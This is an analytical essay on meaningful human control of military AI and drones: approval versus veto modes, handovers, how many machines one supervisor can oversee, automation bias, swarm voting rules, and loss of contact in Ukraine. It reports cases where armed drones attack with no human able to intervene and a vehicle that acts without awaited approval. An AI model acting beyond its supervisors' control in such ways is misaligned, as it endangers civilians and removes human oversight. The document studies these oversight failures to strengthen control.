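The researchers advise armies to use a more complex pattern only for a compelling reason, because it needs much more sophisticated technology and makes responsibility harder to assign. The four reasons they accept are a fast pace, a need for radio silence, poor communication links and a large number of machines. An unpredictable or very risky task is a reason to prefer a simpler pattern.

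By this rule, an army that sends one drone to the quarry with a good radio link should use real-time control, even if the drone could do more by itself. The rule is less helpful in a city where the enemy is jamming radio signals, because real-time control is impossible and the city is too unpredictable for prior control. The army should keep the machine out of the city unless teaming works.

An experiment on medical decisions gives the rule some support. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor in a pandemic. They allocated three intensive-care beds and six ward beds among 16 simulated patients. In one round, software advised them. In another, they and the software each handled some of the patients. In a third, the software handled every patient by itself, using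 medical guidelines and the values the participant had stated earlier.

Participants had more control in the first two arrangements, and their decisions followed the ethical guidelines more closely. They felt less moral strain when the software decided alone. An army that considered only its supervisors' comfort might therefore choose the arrangement that gives them the least control. The experiment was small. Its software also had only a crude model of each person's values, so better instructions might narrow the difference.

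### Whether machines can be teammates yet

Van Diggelen and colleagues concluded that meaningful human control through teaming was "not yet feasible". Even the most sophisticated AI was only beginning to show elementary team behaviour. A machine teammate would have to work out what its partners know and expect, communicate appropriately and manage tasks that depend on one another. The researchers thought language models had made some progress but were still inadequate, citing a 2023 study. Language models have become far more capable since then, so that part of their judgment may be out of date.

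One of the three researchers, Hussein Abbass, has since co-written a more optimistic chapter, *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). It takes its title from the term that Devitt introduced, but bases its version on *mission command*, in which commanders say what they want to achieve and why, and leave subordinates to work out how.

In one fictional example, a commander asks an uncrewed vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to hospital during a battle. The vehicle proposes a fast, exposed route, a partly covered one and a slow, hidden one. The commander chooses the second and tells it to report if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle repeats the orders back before leaving. On the way, it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and informs the commander.

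The chapter examines six principles of mission command and finds that machines could apply five of them, some only in a limited form. The exception is mutual trust, because the vehicle cannot trust the commander, even though the commander can have confidence in the vehicle. A 2020 assessment had given an unqualified yes to only one of the six, accepting risk. The new assessment rests largely on a story in which the vehicle behaves as the writers wanted. The chapter acknowledges that shared understanding between people and machines is still an open research problem, and that nobody has yet properly defined or measured the machine's side of it.

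Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people first work with military AI as a handler works with a working dog, remaining responsible for what happens. Full collaboration is his long-term aim. He also distinguishes trust in a machine's performance from trust in its moral conduct. A system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles may deserve trust in its performance, but not in its moral conduct if it never checks for civilians.

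This distinction matters because teaming requires trust. A hundred successful searches of empty houses would justify trusting a robot to climb stairs, but would be little evidence that it can recognise a frightened child. Better AI may make teaming possible sooner, but soldiers would still need experience of how a particular machine behaves when people are in danger. For now, Wood's handler is the safer model.

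### Approval and veto

In *approval mode*, the machine may attack only if a person says yes. In *veto mode*, it attacks after a set time unless a person says no. Enemark calls these "green-light" and "red-light" arrangements. If the person does not answer because they are busy, confused or cut off, a machine in approval mode does not attack, but one in veto mode does.

Suppose a drone proposes 100 attacks, five of which would wrongly kill civilians. The supervisor fails to answer one proposal in five and judges the rest correctly. In approval mode, none of the five wrongful attacks goes ahead, but neither do 19 of the 95 acceptable ones. In veto mode, all 95 acceptable attacks go ahead, and so does one of the wrongful ones.

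Enemark would choose between the modes based partly on the type of target and on whether civilians or friendly forces may be nearby. He considers it less serious to target objects, such as incoming missiles, than people. Veto mode may be enough against missiles over open sea, where few people are at risk and having a long time to intervene matters less. Approval mode suits riskier cases, especially if people are likely to trust the machine too much. In some cases he would accept neither mode, because the risk is too high for AI to have any part in selecting or attacking targets. He expects even stricter limits in policing, because the police have to protect everyone's lives.

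His two factors conflict in the quarry, where the targets are trucks but people may be near them. Enemark recognises that attacks on objects can kill bystanders, but he doesn't say which factor should prevail. The surroundings should prevail, because the families are in the same danger whether the drone is aiming at them or at the truck beside them. Since people can arrive during the flight, the army should choose the mode based on the surroundings the drone may encounter, not those at launch.

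It should also make the choice hard to reverse. Enemark warns that human control means less if someone can hand it to the machine by flicking a switch. A supervisor under pressure will be tempted to do so.

Approval can also go out of date. If the supervisor approves the strike in the fifth minute, that decision doesn't account for the tractor in the eighteenth. The drone should therefore request approval as late as it safely can, and the supervisor should be able to withdraw it until the last moment. One design in van Diggelen and colleagues' 2023 chapter combines instructions given beforehand with a human decision at the moment of action.

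Annett and Giordano argue that even a late approval may be an empty formality. Bode (2025) gives another reason for this in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*: people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, particularly under stress.

### What makes a handover fair

In a *handover*, a person takes over a decision from the machine. In one version, the person watches for moral problems. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a drone surveying an area at low altitude when its supervisor notices civilians. The supervisor can keep it low for a thorough inspection or send it higher to protect their privacy. In the other version, the machine detects a morally sensitive situation and requests a decision from the person. It may also need to do this when it has low confidence in its own abilities. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, concludes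 that a machine that passes work to people must also account for their workload and trust.

In a fair handover, the person is ready and has enough time and information. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes how a NATO research group turned such conditions into draft requirements for designers. The person must have a real choice of actions and a way to change what the machine does. The machine must give them the information they need to understand the situation and the machine's state, and to predict what it will do next. They must also have enough time to do this, make the decision and carry it out.

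The group left the limits blank for each project to fill in. For the quarry drone, an army might allow 15 seconds for the supervisor to notice the alert, 40 to understand the picture, 20 to check what the drone is about to do, 45 to decide and 10 to send the command. These invented figures add up to 130 seconds. That fits within the seven minutes after the tractor stops, but it is too long if a guard raises his hands five seconds before impact. In that case, the drone has to hold fire before referring the decision to the supervisor.

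Staying ready to take over from a machine takes effort even when nothing is happening. *Teaming up with information agents* (2021) describes a separate handover phase between automatic and manual work, and notes that part of a person's attention must stay on the machine throughout. Without that preparation, the person may be blamed for a decision they had no real chance to make. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic.

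A request also needs a default in case nobody answers. In the story of the wounded soldier, a fallen tree forces the vehicle to consider a detour that would add 7% to the journey, above its 5% limit. It messages the commander, but the message fails and the vehicle takes the detour at once. The commander's approval arrives when it is already partway round. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and it probably is when the patient needs surgery. But the commander had told the vehicle to report a longer detour with a recommendation, without saying whether to wait for a reply. An armed drone that treated silence the same way would in effect be in veto mode, even if its commander thought he had required approval.

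### Missed alarms and too many requests

A machine that hands over moral decisions has to recognise them. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested such a machine with 72 people in a simulated firefighting task. The researchers consulted the Rotterdam fire brigade and surveyed 54 people to build formulas that scored a decision's moral sensitivity from 0 to 6. The machine handed over any decision that scored above a threshold, and participants could also take decisions back from the machine or return them to it.

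For sending a firefighter in to rescue someone, when the building was dangerously hot and the victim was far from the source of the fire, the formula was:

moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse

The score rises as time runs out, and with 40 minutes left it is 4.47. A cautious version of the machine, with a threshold of 3.5, would hand this decision over, while a more autonomous version, with a threshold of 5.0, would keep it. The cautious version starts handing over decisions when about 59 minutes remain, and the more autonomous one when about 29 remain. A high threshold therefore leaves people with the most sensitive decisions and the least time to make them. A military designer should check for the same effect, and could have the machine warn the supervisor well before it hands over a decision.

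Each participant worked with both versions. The cautious version handed 71% of decisions to the participant and the other handed over 19%, yet only 53% of participants noticed the difference. In interviews, participants who had not changed the machine's choices mostly said they trusted it. So a supervisor may not notice that a machine is handing over fewer decisions, and cannot be relied on to catch every alarm it misses.

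Participants took more decisions back when the machine's messages described the possible consequences of each option than when they showed how it had calculated the score or gave no extra information. With the more autonomous version, they did so especially when the stakes were high. This is promising for military displays, but the researchers had written the consequences in advance. A drone over an unfamiliar quarry would have to work them out for itself, and if it had failed to detect the families, it could not warn that they might die.

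Lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but produces more requests. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that a person who has to approve everything may become so overloaded that they lose meaningful control. Suppose a machine meets 40 doubtful situations on a mission, and someone is in danger in two of them. The supervisor has time to judge ten properly and waves the rest through. If the machine refers all 40 in no particular order, the supervisor will on average catch only half a case out of the two. If it refers eight, including one of the dangerous cases, the supervisor will catch that one. The more sensitive setting then protects fewer people, although it misses nothing. (These figures are invented.)

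The machine could rank its requests by urgency and pause the action in question until someone answers. Pausing is easier for a ground robot than for a drone running out of fuel.

### An unexpected civilian in a house search

Suppose three soldiers are searching a house for an armed man. They believe everyone else has left. They send an unarmed, dog-sized robot upstairs with a camera, a heat sensor and a loudspeaker. In a bedroom it finds an old woman sitting on the floor.

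The robot could withdraw, guide her downstairs through the loudspeaker, stay with her or continue the search. The soldiers could also go up to fetch her. Talking to her may alert the armed man, leaving her may put her in the middle of a gunfight, and fetching her puts the soldiers at risk. Who decides depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who decides about the woman |
|---|---|
| Real-time control | The soldier operating the robot, who sees her on the screen |
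| Distributed real-time control | The sergeant, using the operator's picture and what the other soldier knows about the stairs |
| Prior control | The planner, if the instructions cover unarmed people; otherwise nobody does, and the robot continues |
| Goal-based control | Largely the robot, which works out what to do about her while pursuing the goal "find the armed man" |
| Teaming | The sergeant, after the robot has stopped, reported her and suggested what to do |

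Approval and veto could apply to entering rooms, although Enemark designed them for attacks. In approval mode the robot waits for approval at each door, and in veto mode it goes in after, say, ten seconds unless a soldier stops it. Neither mode determines what the robot should do once it has found her. If the robot were armed, it would need at least approval mode under Enemark's factors, because the target is a person and the surroundings are a home.

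Either kind of handover could fail here. In the trial of TNO's simulated robot that van Diggelen and colleagues report, soldiers pointed out that its camera would be only about 70 centimetres above the floor, so it could miss people whom a standing soldier would see. If the woman were lying on a high bed, the robot might report an empty room. If it had already asked about a coat on a chair, a cat and a large doll, the operator might dismiss the fourth request without looking. The soldiers also felt less in control when they didn't know what the robot was doing out of sight, so the operator needs to see where it is and what it is doing even when it isn't requesting a decision.

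A sensible order would have the robot stop, stay quiet and report whenever it finds a person, and leave further decisions to the sergeant. This combines a decision made beforehand with a handover and real-time control, and it doesn't require the robot to judge whether the woman is a civilian. She would still be in danger. The soldiers in the trial warned that an enemy who sees the robot will know that troops are close, so the sergeant may have to decide quickly or already be under fire. The order should therefore name a second soldier who can respond to the robot's reports.

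## How many machines one supervisor can guide, and the case of swarms

A soldier with one robot can look at the screen whenever it reports a person. With six robots in six houses, the soldier may still be deciding what one should do about an old woman when another finds a child. Armies want one person to handle many machines, partly to save money, so they need to know when the machines' requests for guidance will arrive faster than that person can answer them.

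### An estimate from robotics

Roboticists use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate it from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to grasp the robot's situation, decide what it should do and tell it. The estimate is:

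fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 120 seconds without attention and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to deal with it. While the first drone flies alone, the supervisor has time for four others, which makes five drones in all. If the pictures are harder to read and each interaction takes 60 seconds, the estimate drops to three. (These times are invented.)

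Olsen and Goodrich knew the formula was incomplete. Extra robots stop helping when there is no work left for them or they get in one another's way. People can keep only so much in mind, so interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots. Neglect time also depends on trust, since a supervisor who doubts a robot will step in sooner.

A worse flaw for moral guidance is that the formula counts carelessness as efficiency. If the supervisor glances at each drone's proposal for three seconds and approves them all, the estimate rises from 5 drones to 41.

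Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring how fast a robot approaches its goal. By that measure, the supervisor could neglect the quarry drone for all 25 minutes, because it keeps flying towards the trucks. For moral guidance, neglect time should end when the drone might do something that the supervisor would have stopped. That may be a few minutes if families could stop beside the trucks at any moment, and it is a few seconds if a guard could surrender just before impact. A standing order to hold fire near people may raise fan-out more than a better display would, because a drone holding fire can wait for the supervisor's answer as long as its fuel lasts.

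Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that the older fan-out models are too optimistic. Those models use a single number for both what the robot can do alone and how the person chooses to divide attention. Perkins measured the two separately and predicted fan-out more accurately in three experiments. Greater autonomy raised fan-out only when people's attention matched what the robots could do.

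### When every second is taken

Suppose 30 drones each flag one moral question every ten minutes, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to check each one. The checks take 600 seconds, which is the full ten minutes. The supervisor has no time to talk to the commander or to look at anything the drones have not flagged.

The fan-out formula accepts this arrangement. Each drone works for 580 seconds between checks, and 580 ÷ 20 + 1 = 30. The formula therefore gives the number at which the supervisor has no time left, which is not a sensible size for a team. Questions start to queue well before that. If they arrive at random and every check takes exactly 20 seconds, a standard formula from queueing theory gives these average waits:

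| Drones | Share of the supervisor's time | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 24 | 80% | 40 seconds |
| 27 | 90% | 90 seconds |
| 30 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 24 to 27 drones adds an eighth to the work and more than doubles the wait.

Even a light average load gives little protection if the machines attack unless someone objects in time. Suppose a supervisor has only five drones, so that checks take up 17% of the supervisor's time on average, and the drones are in veto mode with a 60-second window. If all five propose an attack at the same moment, the supervisor finishes the checks after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, so two attacks go ahead before the supervisor has judged them. With a 30-second window, four do.

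Alerts are likely to arrive together, because one event can trigger many alerts. Every drone in a valley may see the same convoy, or smoke may drift across all their cameras. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates that ten of its robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they might wait. It suggests putting alerts in a queue and pausing only the robot that is waiting. An army could do something similar by starting the veto clock only when the supervisor opens the alert. It could also give the supervisor one button that holds every pending attack.

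Waiting times reduce the number of drones one person can supervise, even when that person only handles exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to the estimate for a simulated group of identical drones, and the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%. The main cause of delay was operators losing track of the situation. In a highly automated system where people stepped in only for exceptions, as they do in veto mode, capacity still fell by 36%, which would reduce an estimate of five drones to about three.

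### What happened when people supervised several machines

Early experiments with simulated robots gave different limits on how many robots one person could guide. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, but it also found tasks with no such plateau. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the number at eight to twelve.

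In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) put the limit lower, at four to six robots. Twelve people guided two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze to fetch objects, and any robot still inside after eight minutes counted as lost. The teams of six and eight collected the most objects but also lost more robots than the smaller teams. With eight, each robot spent about half its time waiting for the operator. None of the three methods they tried for predicting the best team size was consistently right.

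In a more recent experiment, *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced pilots to supervise drones in a simulated inspection of city buildings. The pilots wore a headset that showed the drones above a miniature model of the site. Each pilot worked for seven minutes each with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilot what was happening.

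| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

When the number of drones rose from 5 to 10, each drone did almost as much work as before, but the pilots' awareness of which drones were in trouble fell by about a quarter. An army that counted only completed inspections would choose 10. In the maze experiment, larger teams similarly brought out more objects but lost more robots. Output can stay high after supervision has started to fail, so an army should limit the number of machines per supervisor based on how well supervisors notice problems.

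With five drones, the pilots had time to improve the routes, but with 15 they mostly reacted to alerts. Reacting to alerts may be good enough when a drone loses its satellite signal, which it can detect by itself. But it is a poor way to protect the families in the quarry, because a drone that mistakes them for guards will not raise an alert.

Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 for this task, using a version of the formula without the plus one. They call it an upper bound and treat five to ten drones as the practical range. The study had only six pilots, too few for precise conclusions, and the drones faced no enemy fire or deception. Delays and poor images in a real operation would probably lower the number.

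Fleets also change size during a mission. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies in which 16 and 18 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour. They were less accurate when the group had grown by eight or more drones since the previous clip. Small changes made little difference to accuracy, but after a small reduction, people tended to report a higher workload than usual for that number of drones.

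Noticing that a coloured dot has vanished is much simpler than judging whether a family is in danger, so these results provide little evidence about how many armed drones a person can guide. They do suggest that a supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones needs time to adjust. Hunt and colleagues also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, because the right limit depends heavily on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

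### When people trust the machine too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to overestimate how reliable a machine's output is and to ignore signs that it is wrong. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark thinks it probably caused some incidents in which crews of the Patriot air defence system failed to override it when it identified friendly aircraft as enemy targets. He adds that people defer to machines not only out of laziness but also because they may feel they have no choice in a fast and confusing situation. A supervisor with too many drones is therefore more likely to accept wrong answers from them, as well as late ones.

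*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their real work.

This is encouraging for trained drone crews, but an army should not rely on it. An expert who is good at reviewing one recommendation may do much worse with five alerts to review in 60 seconds. Experience can also make people less careful. After a drone's proposals have been right 200 times, even a conscientious supervisor has a reason to look less closely at the next one.

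Trusting a system too little also takes up a supervisor's attention. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles, describes people who distrust a system and constantly monitor or override it. A supervisor who double-checks every harmless turn of one drone has less time for another drone that is about to attack.

An army could measure how its own crews respond to advice by adapting the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which drew participants from the US Military Academy and the general public. Participants first decided for themselves whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received right or wrong advice from a person or an algorithm, expressed with high or low confidence, and could change their answer. This design lets researchers count how often bad advice turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The same order could help during a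 mission. If the display showed the picture a few seconds before the drone's label, the supervisor would have a chance to see eight tired people before reading the word "guards".

### Why a swarm is a different task

UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that "swarm" has no agreed definition, and describes swarms as robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. By that description, thirty drones that each answer to a supervisor but do not coordinate with each other are not a swarm. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, adds that an operator steers a swarm, or parts of it, as a group.

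By this definition, a large attack need not involve a swarm. In June 2025 Ukraine sent about 100 small drones against Russian airbases, but each reportedly had its own pilot, according to Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026). A swarm of that size could need fewer people to guide it because the machines handle much of the coordination themselves.

Verbruggen describes four ways to organise a swarm. One machine may command the others, or a hierarchy may pass tasks down through several layers. Without a central planner, the machines can agree on a plan, for instance by voting, or each can respond to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock. Leaderless swarms need less contact with the operator, so they cope better with jamming, but they are less predictable because each machine acts on what it can detect nearby. Cheap drones make a swarm easier to replace but have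 worse sensors. Leaderless control and cheap hardware therefore appeal to armies but make swarms harder to control. Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be a few decades away, but that estimate looks too cautious after a reported swarm attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine.

Guidance written for a single drone can fail when an army gives it to a swarm. Suppose each of 12 drones may film a family's courtyard for no more than two minutes. Every drone stays within the limit, but they arrive one after another, and the family is watched for 24 minutes. The limit has to apply to the whole swarm, so the drones must keep a shared count of the time they have filmed.

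Mistakes can also spread between machines. Suppose every drone is programmed to turn towards a vehicle when its two nearest neighbours do. Two drones mistake a tractor for a truck and turn, then their neighbours turn, and soon the whole swarm is heading for the tractor. To the supervisor, this may look like strong agreement, although only two drones identified the tractor as a truck and the rest followed their neighbours.

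The display can hide such details. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about disaster response, points out that software has already filtered, combined and ranked what a swarm's operator sees. Some of this processing is necessary, because nobody can watch 50 camera feeds. But a map that shades part of the valley red for "hostile activity" gives the supervisor no way to notice two families on a tractor. The supervisor needs to be able to open the images behind the shading and see which drones gave conflicting readings.

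### Rules that turn many readings into one action

Someone has to decide how a swarm turns its members' readings into an action. Oktenli describes three patterns he sees in the war in Ukraine.

Small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war attacked only when every drone had met its own targeting threshold, and people gave explicit confirmations along the way. A larger operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, and its designers expect to lose many. Analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes as a third pattern, in which one drone leads and the rest follow. If an enemy misleads the leader, every follower makes the same error.

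These patterns affect who can answer for an attack afterwards, which is Oktenli's main concern, but they also affect who gets hurt. The second pattern defines success by the number of hits, which leaves out the harm. If each of 100 drones independently has a 2% chance of striking the wrong place, there is an 87% chance that at least one will do so, and the operation may still count as a success.

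A swarm can also apply a threshold to identification, for example by letting its members vote. Suppose five drones look at the people beside the trucks. Each has a 20% chance of mistaking families for guards and a 90% chance of correctly recognising a lawful target, and their errors are independent. With these invented figures, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | Chance of attacking when families are there | Chance of attacking when the target is lawful |
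|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 59% |
| At least three must agree | 5.8% | 99% |
| The leader decides | 20% | 90% |

Whoever chooses the rule decides how much risk to civilians the army will accept in order to miss fewer targets. That is a moral decision, and an engineer may make it while only trying to improve accuracy.

The first rule is the safest for people on the ground, because any drone that recognises a family can stop the attack. It also blocks 41% of the lawful attacks, though the drones may be able to look again from another angle. An enemy could exploit this rule by fooling one drone, but fooling the leader under the leader rule would have far worse results. Following a leader would be safer than voting if the leader had a much better camera and failed to recognise a family only 1% of the time.

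The figures for the first two rules depend heavily on the drones making mistakes independently. Five drones that run the same software and look from the same side will tend to make the same mistake. If they always erred together, even unanimous agreement would leave a 20% chance of attacking the families. Different sensors and viewing angles would help more than extra copies of the same drone.

Designers fix the rule before the swarm flies, so a supervisor cannot add a human decision that the design left out. The Lieber Institute article therefore recommends that legal reviewers examine the rule as part of the weapons review and identify where a person makes a judgment in each mode of operation. Reviewers should also ask for the error rates, because a swarm can follow a rule that includes a clearly identified human decision and still kill the families too often.

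### Making the load manageable

The simplest remedy is to give each supervisor fewer machines. In the example with 30 drones, halving the number cuts the average wait to ten seconds and leaves the supervisor free half the time. The supervisor needs that time to handle alerts that arrive together and to look for problems that no drone has reported, though the spare time can look like waste to a budget officer. The army should base the limit on the busiest part of the mission, since a number that works over empty hills may be far too high over a town.

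Slower machines can help too. Olsen and Goodrich observed that slowing a robot lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next place where it needs instructions. If a drone flew at half speed and met a new situation every 240 seconds instead of every 120, the estimate with 30-second interactions would rise from five drones to nine. This works for a drone photographing a road, but it does not help with problems that come to the drone, such as the tractor, and a slower drone spends longer over people's homes. Enemark notes that armies may also refuse to slow their AI if that lets an enemy act first. Commanders can often delay an attack on parked trucks, but they can hardly delay a ship's response to a missile attack.

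A second supervisor halves each person's share of the work if both know which drones are theirs. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a study in which 14 pairs of people each controlled eight robots, warns that operators who are not engaged in the task can lose touch with it, and that trust in the other operators also matters. Dividing the drones by area would make it clear who should respond. The army would also need a plan for losing one of the supervisors. If the remaining supervisor suddenly took over 15 more drones, Hunt and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy would suffer, so most of those drones should hold fire or return to base.

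Grouping questions saves the most time. If ten drones ask about the same convoy, ten separate checks take 200 seconds, whereas one careful check of the whole group might take 40. Two of the pilots in Xu and colleagues' study suggested control groups, such as one for all the drones inspecting the same building. But Perkins found that commanding groups, although necessary for large teams, makes it harder to observe and direct individual machines.

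That loss matters much more when a supervisor approves attacks than when they stop them. A supervisor can safely tell ten drones at once to hold fire, because a mistake usually means only a delay. Permission to attack ten trucks requires ten judgments, since the families may have stopped beside just one of them. An army could therefore let supervisors stop attacks by the whole group but approve them only one at a time. This would sacrifice some of the speed that makes swarms attractive. An army that could not accept that would have to admit that nobody was judging each attack separately.

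### Improving the supervisor instead

Some militaries have considered ways to increase how many machines one person can supervise. Enemark examines the "Loyal Wingman", an armed drone that flies alongside a crewed fighter. The US Air Force has envisaged one pilot supervising up to five. A nearby supervisor's signal arrives a few seconds sooner than one from another continent and is harder to jam. But the pilot also has to fly and fight, and information from the drones may add to the overload.

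Air forces have long used drugs to keep pilots awake. Britain issued the amphetamine Benzedrine in the Second World War, and the US Air Force authorised another amphetamine in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War before it switched to modafinil. Drugs take time to work, though, and an alert pilot may still be unable to keep track of five drones.

A more ambitious idea is a brain-computer interface, a device on or inside the head that passes signals between the brain and a machine. Enemark accepts that it might let a pilot stop a wrongful strike sooner, because signals in the brain are typically faster than movements of the hand. He still opposes it for two reasons. If a captured pilot had an implant that could still summon a drone, the enemy might regard the pilot as a continuing threat and deny them a prisoner's protection. A pilot might also come to feel at one with the AI, so that overriding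 it no longer made sense to them.

The first objection applies only to implants, and an air force could reduce the danger by using a device that worked only in the cockpit. The second is speculative but harder to answer, since a supervisor who cannot tell the machine's suggestions from their own thoughts has no independent judgment. The likely benefit also looks small. If a brain link saved one second of each 20-second check, the 30 drones in the earlier example would still take up 95% of the supervisor's time, and removing two drones instead would free more time than the link.

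Designers of the Tempest, a fighter planned by Britain, Italy and Japan, have reportedly considered putting sensors in the pilot's helmet to detect when the pilot is overwhelmed, so that the AI could take over. That makes sense for keeping the aircraft in the air, but if the AI also took over the weapons, it would decide whether to fire just when the situation had become too difficult for the pilot. It would be safer for the drones to hold fire until the pilot could look again.

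## When the supervisor cannot reach the machine

A drone can wait for its supervisor to look again before it fires only if the two are still in contact. If a jammer cuts the link to the quarry drone in the sixteenth minute, two minutes before the tractor stops beside the trucks, the supervisor never sees the families. Even if a scout near the quarry rang to warn about them, the supervisor could not call off the strike. The families' safety then depends on the orders people wrote before launch and on what the drone can detect by itself.

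Losing contact is the hardest test of guidance during a mission, because the supervisor loses sight of the situation and the ability to intervene at the same time. It also tends to happen near the target, where the moral decisions are made, since armies put jammers around what they expect an enemy to attack.

### Why contact fails

A jammer drowns out the radio signal between a drone and its pilot. Jamming has become ubiquitous on the front lines in Ukraine, according to the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025). A low-flying drone can also lose the signal when a hill or building blocks it. Steep dives sometimes break the satellite link of the Hornet, a strike drone that Ukraine uses, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The pilot then loses contact just as the attack begins.

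Crews may also keep radio silence to hide from the enemy, who can locate a transmitter. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week after an elite Russian drone unit began attacking well behind the front, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Even a working link can be too slow to help. A pilot chasing an attack drone sees each swerve slightly late, and the correction takes more time to arrive.

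Armies have found ways to stay in contact with their drones. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But a drone is useless once its cable is cut. According to Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, Russia has equipped long-range attack drones with mesh networks, which let them relay one another's signals.

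A communications link lets an operator spare people, but it doesn't make the operator want to. Moroziuk also describes video from small drones whose pilots stalk civilians on their way to work.

### What happened in Ukraine

The best-known cases differ in how much people had decided before they lost or gave up contact.

| Case | Who chose the target | What the software chose | Could anyone stop it? |
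|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on an apparent tank, reported in November 2025 | The pilot | How to follow the target | Not after losing the link |
| Russian V2U drones, from 2025 | People probably chose the area | Reportedly the individual target | Yes, on versions with a working modem |
| Ten drones near Bakhmut, about 2024 | People chose the area | Reportedly everything to attack there | No |
| Petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Operators chose the station | Reportedly the propane tanks | Apparently not |
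| Ground robots holding positions, late 2025 | Remote operators | Nothing, as far as is known | Yes, while the link held |

The tank strike is the most ordinary of these cases. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that he could not have hit the target, 20 kilometres away, without guidance software. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if the link fails. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame writes in Salon that this drone's link was disrupted. The Reuters report strongly implies this but doesn't say it outright. The Decoder's *Ukraine conflict* describes an earlier strike on a tank in which software took over after jamming cut the link.

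The pilot's choice is less exact than it sounds. Mex said his software has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, so if he marks a car from two or three kilometres away, it adjusts its aim to the vehicle. This helps when there is one vehicle on an empty road, but if a tank and an ambulance stood side by side, the adjustment could determine which one the drone hit.

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence announced that the drone could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Only some versions lack communications, though people often describe the V2U as having none. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and United24 Media reported that operators could take manual control. McAuliffe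 says that versions recovered in late 2025 had no external communications. Yet Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, has also reported a Chinese mesh modem on a V2U, according to UNIAN.

It is also unclear when the V2U was first used. Beskrestnov had been reporting V2Us since May 2025, but Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* mentions signs of them from February.

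The claim about Bakhmut comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company, who described the attack to New Scientist in June 2026. According to the Ukrainian site Glavcom, which relayed his account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked whatever their software recognised in a set area. Nobody had a video feed or could intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, but there is no footage of the attack itself.

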